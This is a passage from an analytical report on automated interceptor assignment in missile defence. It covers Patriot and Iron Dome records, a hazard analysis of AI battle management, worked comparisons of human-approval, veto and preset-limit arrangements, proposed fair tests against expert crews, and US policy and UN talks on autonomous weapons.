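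The other well-known failure to fire was at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks on 25 February 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers. Government auditors found that a Patriot battery had been running for about 100 hours and that a rounding error had put its clock out by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the battery looked for the missile in the wrong place and did not fire. This tracking failure happened before the battery could assign an interceptor.

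The best-documented disasters come from a wrong picture of what is in the sky, or from people and units failing to share a correct one. Misidentification is the most common fault.

Assignment may matter more than the record shows, because poor assignments are less visible than friendly fire. When armed forces shoot down one of their own jets, they investigate and recover the wreckage. When a missile gets through because a crew fired three interceptors at another target, the public may learn only that it got through. An unnecessary second shot at a target that the first had already destroyed may attract no attention.

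Assignment was also fairly easy in these cases. In 2003 the coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries and faced nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, so it rarely had to choose which missile not to intercept. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, poor assignment could lead to far more deaths than mistaken identity.

The second DASH sprint started with targets already identified, and the decoy game did not penalise firing at a civilian aircraft. These contests between people and machines can show which assigns weapons better, but they do not test the machine on the errors behind the best-documented disasters.

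### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, doesn't fire at every rocket, and choosing not to fire is an assignment decision. The system's radar tracks a rocket early in flight, and a computer predicts where it will land. If the predicted point is on open ground, the system doesn't launch an interceptor. In the static formula, such a rocket has a value close to zero, so intercepting it would save almost nothing.

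The prediction is uncertain, so the decision depends on probabilities. If q is the chance that the rocket will hit a defended area, V the loss if it does, p the probability of kill and c the value of keeping the interceptor for later, firing is worthwhile when:

q × V × p > c

Suppose a hit on a town does 50 units of harm, an interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a rocket, and keeping the interceptor is worth 1 unit. The defender should fire if the chance of a hit on the town is more than about 2 per cent. If interceptors become scarce and keeping one is worth 10 units, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent. The computer can do this calculation for many rockets at once, but people have to decide which areas to defend and how much a hit on each would matter.

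Israeli military figures from the November 2012 fighting with armed groups in Gaza show how many interceptors a defence can save by not firing at rockets that will fall on open ground. Of 1,506 rockets, 152 failed at launch, 875 fell on open ground, 58 hit built-up areas and Iron Dome intercepted 421. Firing one interceptor at each rocket that did not fail at launch would have taken 1,354 interceptors. Firing one at each rocket that Iron Dome intercepted or that hit a built-up area would have taken 479, about a third as many.

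Iron Dome is therefore the clearest example in service of automated assignment that improves on a simple rule. Nobody gave the same rockets to a crew without the computer, so this is not evidence that the computer outperforms expert crews. Iron Dome also has an easier identification task, because short-range rockets follow an arc that no airliner flies. The result may not carry over to a cruiser in a busy air corridor.

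The same figures can produce very different success rates. Iron Dome's rate was 88 per cent counting only the rockets that it intercepted or that hit built-up areas, but 28 per cent counting all the rockets launched. The first rate is the better measure of interception, because the second misleadingly counts sensible decisions not to fire as failures. Even the 88 per cent depends on what counts as an interception, which became the main issue in the dispute over Patriot in 1991.

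### Counting Patriot's hits in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. The Army first estimated that Patriot had succeeded against 80 per cent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, then lowered these figures to 70 and 40 per cent. In 1992 congressional auditors found that only about 9 per cent of engagements had the strongest evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

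The 9 per cent is the share of engagements with the strongest evidence that Patriot destroyed a warhead. It is not an estimate of Patriot's success rate, because Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such evidence. The Army's much higher figures therefore depended on weaker evidence.

The physical evidence was ambiguous. Many Scuds broke up as they fell, so a Patriot could hit the body of a missile and leave the warhead intact. A crater showed that something had landed, but not whether a Patriot had damaged it or pushed it off course. If nobody found a crater, the warhead might have been destroyed or might have fallen unnoticed in the desert.

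The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, as co-author of an influential study criticising Patriot's performance. He and a colleague examined television footage and concluded that Patriot had destroyed very few warheads, if any. Critics replied that ordinary video was too slow to show whether an interception had succeeded. At 30 frames a second, two missiles closing at 3 kilometres a second get 100 metres nearer between frames, so footage can miss their closest approach. Video is better at showing an obvious failure, such as a warhead that continues to the ground and explodes.

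Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war very confident in Patriot, and that this confidence led to complacency and too much trust in automatic mode. If the Army had reported a range from 9 to 70 per cent, its crews might have been more sceptical of the system in 2003.

The evidence from 2003 is better because other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements well enough to confirm them. With only nine engagements, however, the true success rate could be as low as about 72 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if all nine succeeded. The improvement since 1991 also cannot be credited to Patriot alone. The Defense Science Board notes that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were relatively slow and, unlike the earlier Scuds, did not break up, although their short range made them somewhat demanding targets.

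Counts of interceptors are easier to obtain but don't show whether crews used them well. In June 2025 Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, and American forces helped defend it with land- and ship-based interceptors. Suppose a defence in such a war fires 100 interceptors at 50 missiles, two at each. If each interceptor has a 0.7 probability of kill, shoot-look-shoot would do as well with 65 on average. The crews therefore wasted 35 interceptors if they had time to look between shots and none if they didn't, but the count is 100 in both cases.

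### What the other decision-maker would have done

Judging whether a machine or a crew decided better in a real raid requires knowing what the other would have achieved in the same raid, which nobody can observe. The Vincennes inquiry had recordings of the aircraft's position, the operators' actions and the information on their consoles, but the officers who reviewed the inquiry still disagreed about whether correct reports would have changed the captain's decision.

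Commanders do not choose automatic mode at random, so comparing its record with that of human crews can mislead, even across many engagements. They are more likely to use it in heavy attacks. Suppose that automatic mode lets through 10 per cent of missiles in raids of 50, and crews let through 5 per cent in raids of three. The crews have the better record, but they might have let through 30 per cent of the missiles in the larger raids. Automatic mode could also look safer than it is, if commanders use it mainly where there are few friendly aircraft to hit.

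Investigators can replay recorded radar data through new software to see what it would have recommended. A replay of the Vincennes data might show whether a program would have reported the aircraft as climbing and probably civilian, but not whether a captain in the middle of a gun battle would have believed the report. A replay also becomes less reliable after the first decision that differs from the real one. If the software had held fire, the recordings could not show what the aircraft would have done next, because in reality the missiles hit it.

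## Safety analysis, testing and rules on human control

A hazard analysis lists possible failures before a system enters service, so that engineers can prevent them or limit the damage. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) carried out such an analysis for AI in air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. They were a team of five master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, including two who worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one who was a Marine Corps officer and pilot.

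### From a model of the engagement to a list of failures

The students first divided a model of a generic engagement into four functions: sensing the threat, communicating, engaging, and assessing the kill. Weapon assignment falls partly under communicating, where the crew and the software settle on a course of action, and partly under engaging, where they select a launcher. The students listed 30 safety concerns across the four functions, such as ranking threats badly, selecting an offline launcher, and mistaking a miss for a kill.

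They then wrote three scenarios and drew fault trees for them. A fault tree starts with an accident, such as a missile hitting its target, and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. In the first scenario, a crew facing a ballistic missile with a suspected nuclear warhead disagrees with the software's recommendation. In the second, a destroyer's software has recorded only harmless surveillance drones, so it classifies a small hostile swarm as harmless too. In the third, software at a higher headquarters recommends attacking enemy bombers, while the software defending an airfield prioritises cruise missiles that bombers have already launched.

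The scenarios produced 29 failure modes, or specific ways the system can fail. Fifteen involve errors in the AI's programming, eight involve the interaction between people and software, and two involve enemy interference. Some belong to more than one group. The students rated each failure mode for likelihood and impact on five-point scales, suggested mitigations, and matched each mitigation to a stage of the system's development.

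The students based the ratings on their own judgement and acknowledge that they can't quantify the risks of a hypothetical system. Two of their ratings assume that the software is reliable, which the analysis was meant to examine. In the first scenario, they rate a crew's failure to decide in time as a high risk, but the software's failure to make a timely recommendation as a low one, because they expect the software to produce one in time. For computer systems in general, they rate the impact of user error as minor because the AI will be making the recommendations.

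Cruz and colleagues also average the ratings to get an overall risk for each scenario. The overall risk for the first scenario is moderate, although at least five of its 15 ratings are high. An average is misleading when any one failure is enough to cause the accident. If five independent failures each have a 2 per cent chance of occurring in a raid, the average is 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10 per cent. The list of failures is more useful than the ratings because engineers can turn each item into a test.

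### What the failures would do to an assignment

The example with missiles A and B (values of 10 and 4, three interceptors, a 0.7 probability of kill) shows the losses that some of these failures would cause.

Wrong input data can lead a sound algorithm to a poor plan. If the software lists all three interceptors as ready, it assigns two to missile A and one to missile B. But if the launcher holding the interceptor meant for B is offline, nothing is fired at B and the expected loss is 4.9. With a correct inventory, the software would have fired one interceptor at each missile, for an expected loss of 4.2.

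Mistaking a miss for a kill reduces the benefit of shoot-look-shoot. The earlier two-round plan fires one interceptor at each missile and keeps the third for a survivor, with an expected loss of 1.512. If the sensors detect every kill but misclassify 10 per cent of misses as kills, and the defender holds fire when both missiles appear destroyed, the expected loss rises to 1.76. When about 24 per cent of misses are misclassified, it reaches 2.1, the same as for firing all three interceptors at once without looking.

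To deal with bad data, Cruz and colleagues recommend backups, regular audits and testing every update before installation. They also say the software must allow for failed components when it calculates a plan.

An unfamiliar raid can cause a failure before assignment begins. In the drone scenario, the software classifies the hostile swarm as harmless, so the assignment algorithm never receives it as a target. Past encounters are weak evidence that a new swarm is harmless. If a ship has met 50 swarms and all were harmless, up to about 6 per cent of swarms could still be hostile, at 95 per cent confidence. With the values used earlier for Iron Dome, firing is worthwhile if the chance of a damaging hit is more than about 2 per cent. The ship would need more than 130 harmless encounters to be confident that the risk was below that level.

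Firing at every swarm carries its own risk, because shooting at surveillance drones could provoke a real attack. The calculation also assumes that the next swarm will resemble earlier ones, which an enemy can exploit. The students describe an enemy who sends harmless swarms until the software learns to ignore them, then sends an armed swarm that looks the same. They recommend updating the data on enemy tactics at least monthly, but this would not help against a deception the enemy has not used before.

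An intruder could also tamper more directly, by swapping the values of A and B. The software would then fire one interceptor at A and two at B, and the true expected loss would rise from 2.1 to 3.36. An officer might not notice, because the plan would still engage both missiles and use every interceptor. The recommended safeguards include encryption, firewalls, access limits and regular audits. An audit might find the change only after the raid, so the crew would also need to compare the values with a separate copy of the commander's priorities at the start of each watch.

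A crew that approves the plan with the swapped values would be showing automation bias, and one that rejects a sound plan would be showing algorithm aversion. The scenarios deal only with too little trust. None of the 29 failure modes is a crew accepting a bad recommendation, although the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had accepted the system's mistaken classification.

The main way to reduce disagreement between the crew and the software is to program the software with the crew's own procedures and keep both up to date. However, software that always followed a doctrine of firing two interceptors at each threat could never improve on that doctrine and would repeat any mistake in it.

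Two programs can also conflict, as in the airfield scenario. If two launchers have one interceptor each and run separate software, both programs will choose A, and the expected loss is 4.9 instead of 4.2. The students recommend that programmers consult all the services before deployment. Commanders would also have to decide in advance which program's plan takes priority.

### Eight threats in one minute

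Cruz and colleagues suggest a manual override as an option for future systems, but an operator needs time to use it. They also note that keeping a person in the decision slows the engagement. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much such delays can matter.

A crew has 90 seconds of warning before eight threats arrive. It loses 30 of those seconds because the sensors need time to establish tracks and interceptors must launch well before impact. This leaves 60 seconds, or 7.5 seconds per decision if one officer handles the threats in turn.

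Suppose an officer has about a minute to check eight tracks, and each check takes ten seconds. The officer can check only six. If the officer must approve each shot, the defence does not fire at the other two tracks, but if the officer supervises with a veto, it fires at them without a human check.

A third arrangement is to set limits beforehand. The commander could, for example, let the system fire by itself only at tracks too fast to be aircraft, and leave the rest to the officer.

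To compare the three arrangements, suppose that seven of the eight tracks are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled as a missile. The defence has time to fire one interceptor at each track, with a 0.7 probability of kill. The officer checks tracks in random order and always recognises the aircraft. Six of the missiles fall within the commander's limits, but the seventh and the aircraft do not, so under the third arrangement the officer has a full minute to check two tracks.

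| Arrangement | Missiles that get through, on average | Chance of shooting down the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each shot | 3.3 | 0% |
| Supervise with a veto | 2.1 | 17.5% |
| Set limits beforehand | 2.1 | 0% |

Approving each shot protects the aircraft but lets through 1.2 more missiles on average. Setting limits beforehand works best because the limits separate the doubtful tracks from the clear ones. Some of this benefit comes from checking the right tracks first, since an officer with a veto who started with the slowest tracks would also have found the aircraft.

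The third arrangement fails badly if the limits are wrong. If the system mistook the aircraft for one of the fast missiles, it would fire automatically and have a 70 per cent chance of shooting the aircraft down. The Tornado was lost after its flight path matched criteria that were too broad. Before relying on such limits, a commander would want engineers to test them against recordings of friendly and civilian flights.

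Human checks can also fail. If the officer fails to spot the aircraft 12 per cent of the time, about as often as the nurses accepted bad advice, the chance of shooting it down becomes about 6 per cent with approval, 24 per cent with a veto and 8 per cent with limits.

The best arrangement also depends on the size and speed of the raid. With 120 seconds of warning and the same 30 seconds lost, the officer has 11.25 seconds per decision and can check all eight tracks. In that case, requiring the officer to approve each shot lets through no more missiles than the other arrangements. With 16 threats and 90 seconds of warning, the officer has only 3.75 seconds per decision.

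Shoot-look-shoot adds decisions. If 30 per cent of eight missiles survive the first shot, the officer has 2.4 more decisions to make on average. The time for each decision falls below six seconds, even before subtracting the interceptors' flight time.

A commander could require approval in small raids and switch to preset limits in large ones. Every crew would then always have to know which arrangement was in force. The interceptor that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 was launched after an officer lost track of this.

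### A fair test against expert crews

Cruz and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon decide how to verify and validate AI in missile defence systems and commission a study of its reliability. They don't design a test to compare the software with trained crews, but the weaknesses of earlier contests suggest what such a test would need.

The crew and the software should receive the same tracks, with the same errors and delays, and the same priorities from the commander. The simulator should not give the software information that real sensors could not supply, such as advance knowledge of which decoy a missile will follow. If engineers need a day to convert the briefing into a form the software can use, the crew should also have a day to study it.

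The automated system and the human experts should also face the same deadline, set by the latest time at which launching an interceptor would still be useful. The organisers can then score what happens to the missiles and the defended assets, so that speed counts only if it improves the defence.

Crews should work in their own roles. A Patriot crew should defend with Patriot, and a tactical action officer should have the usual team and displays. The organisers should publish each crew's experience and results, so that readers can compare the software with both the best crews and the average crew.

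A simulator can count leakers (missiles that get past the defence) regardless of who made the plan, but people may still have to judge whether an identification was reasonable on the evidence. These judges should not know which decisions came from the software, and the organisers should fix the scoring rules before the test begins. The organisers should also report attacks on friendly and civilian aircraft separately from leakers, because with a single combined score, a tool could make up for shooting down an airliner by stopping a few more missiles.

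The organisers should publish results for every tool, since the best result of several is usually partly due to luck. They should also publish results for the one-at-a-time rule. If a learned policy beats the crews by no more than this rule does, the benefit comes from coordination or fast arithmetic and doesn't require machine learning.

The test needs at least four kinds of raid:

- ordinary attacks;
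- attacks with decoys;
- attacks during which a sensor or launcher fails;
- attacks with threats that neither the crews nor the developers have met before.

The developers should not see any of these raids in advance. The organisers could reproduce the drone deception by including harmless swarms in several sessions and then arming one that looks the same.

The number of raids matters as well as their variety. Suppose that the software lets through an average of half a missile fewer per raid than the crews, and that this difference varies between raids with a standard deviation of 1.5. The organisers would need about 70 raids, each played by both the software and a crew, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 280 to detect it in each of the four kinds of raid. At 15 minutes per raid, 14 crews could share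 the 280 raids and play for five hours each. The organisers would need more raids if the crews differed greatly in skill.

### What American policy allows

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

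Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets and the software only helps with tasks such as ranking them or timing the shots. Because the distinction depends on who selects the targets, software that assigns interceptors only to targets an officer has approved would probably count as semi-autonomous, even if nobody reviewed its choice of interceptors.

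The directive generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts some defensive systems. The exemption covers local defence of an occupied base, or of a crewed ship or other platform by a system on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks. The system must be operator-supervised, meaning that a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. It must also select only materiel targets, which are equipment and not people.

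A destroyer defending itself and a battery defending an air base seem to fit this exemption. A system defending a whole country might not, because it would protect much more than one base or platform. Materiel normally includes aircraft, so the exemption also seems to cover systems that might fire at crewed aircraft.

The exemption relies on an operator being able to intervene in time, and a veto is useful only for engagements the operator has time to assess. In the illustration with eight threats, the officer could stop any engagement but had time to check only six of the tracks.

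Exempt systems still have to pass realistic tests. The directive requires evidence that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. It also requires further testing if machine learning changes how the system operates. The monthly updates that Cruz and colleagues recommend could therefore require monthly testing.

This policy may be about to change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, apparently Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed in September, but a limited search found no report of a new version by December.

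Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress is considering its own rules, and a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the department doesn't regard that mode as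 AI or its decisions as critical.

### Faster approval and uncertain monitoring

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

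The memo treats delay as a risk, which is reasonable because a base without a defence is exposed while it waits for approval. But a review at one site may not cover the dangers at another. Limits that are safe at a remote desert base may be unsafe near a civilian airport, even with identical equipment. Much will depend on whether reviewers count different air traffic as a material change.

Systems reviewed before fielding also need monitoring afterwards, and it is unclear how much of that the Pentagon will do. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether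 anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment.

Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to show how common the problem is. A lack of monitoring would be serious for missile-defence software, because many of the mitigations in the hazard analysis are audits and updates after deployment.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

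The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called the mandate watered down, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

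No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons currently limits missile defences. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law still applies. This law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries secured the removal of some safeguards from the experts' earlier draft before the conference. These were requirements for a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike and for systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

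If the verification requirement meant checking every target during a raid, about as many extra missiles would get through as when operators approve each shot, which was 1.2 in the illustration. Engineers can test for reliability and predictability beforehand, so these requirements take no time during an engagement. A treaty could therefore require both and still allow automatic fire in heavy raids.

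### Whether defence should be an exception

Directive 3000.09 allows supervised autonomy for defending bases and ships against sudden or saturating attacks. Hawley and the Defense Science Board, despite their criticism of Patriot, also considered automation necessary against heavy missile attacks. The case for an exception is that the intended targets are weapons and not people, that the attacker leaves little time to decide, and that many people may die if the defender does nothing. A defender can also choose in advance where the system operates and what it may fire at.

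The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits that would also cover defensive systems. According to Anews, it called after the conference for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and for restrictions on all others. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrictions on other autonomous systems. Both proposals would probably restrict a defence that fires only at missiles, rather than ban it, as long as its behaviour was predictable and people could control it.

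In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, on the area, duration and scale of their use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. It also called for human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Commanders can already set many of these limits for missile defences, so the disagreement there is partly about whether the limits should be compulsory.

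The risk of misidentification weakens the case for a broad exception, because a missile defence system can attack an aircraft with people on board, as happened in the accidents described earlier. Attackers' ability to use the same assignment software, as in the second Air Force sprint, also weakens it, because the software's design alone doesn't show whether it is defensive. An exception would therefore have to depend on how armed forces use the software.

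Learned policies are harder to predict than fixed rules. Engineers can work out how a fixed rule will respond to a given input by reading the rule, but they have to run a neural network on many inputs and may miss an unusual combination that produces a dangerous response. Preset limits on where and at what the system may fire would reduce the harm from some of these errors, even if nobody could explain the network's choices.

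### Programmes now under way

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, is the largest programme in which these questions may arise. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI as the programme develops its command-and-control system. Faster decisions could mean faster tracking, assignment or permission to fire. Only faster permission necessarily reduces the time a person has to decide whether to shoot, and faster tracking or assignment could increase it.

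In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. NDTV quotes him as promising to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". This might mean that a person approves each shot, that a person can veto it, or that the system operates within preset limits, so the promise gives little guidance on how much time a person should have or what information they should see.

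In September the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software to combine data from satellites, radar and other sensors into warnings of missile and space threats. The unit requested alerts that support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", according to Military Times. The software would help identify and track threats, but the request does not include assigning interceptors.

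The same tool could therefore be used under several arrangements of human control, but the accuracy required would differ between them. A false alert is a nuisance if an analyst can investigate it, but one sent directly to an automatic weapon could cause a launch, as the false ballistic missile track did in 2003. The request calls for each alert to include a confidence score, and a commander could require a higher score for automatic action. This would be safe only if tests showed that the scores were accurate, for example that about 1 in 100 alerts marked 99 per cent was wrong.

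The Defense Innovation Unit wants results displayed within five seconds of data arriving, and preferably within two. In the illustration with eight threats, an extra five seconds of delay at the start would cut the time per decision from 7.5 seconds to 6.9. Contractors must also show that their software is faster and more accurate than "existing baseline systems", but the reported requirements do not include a comparison with trained crews.
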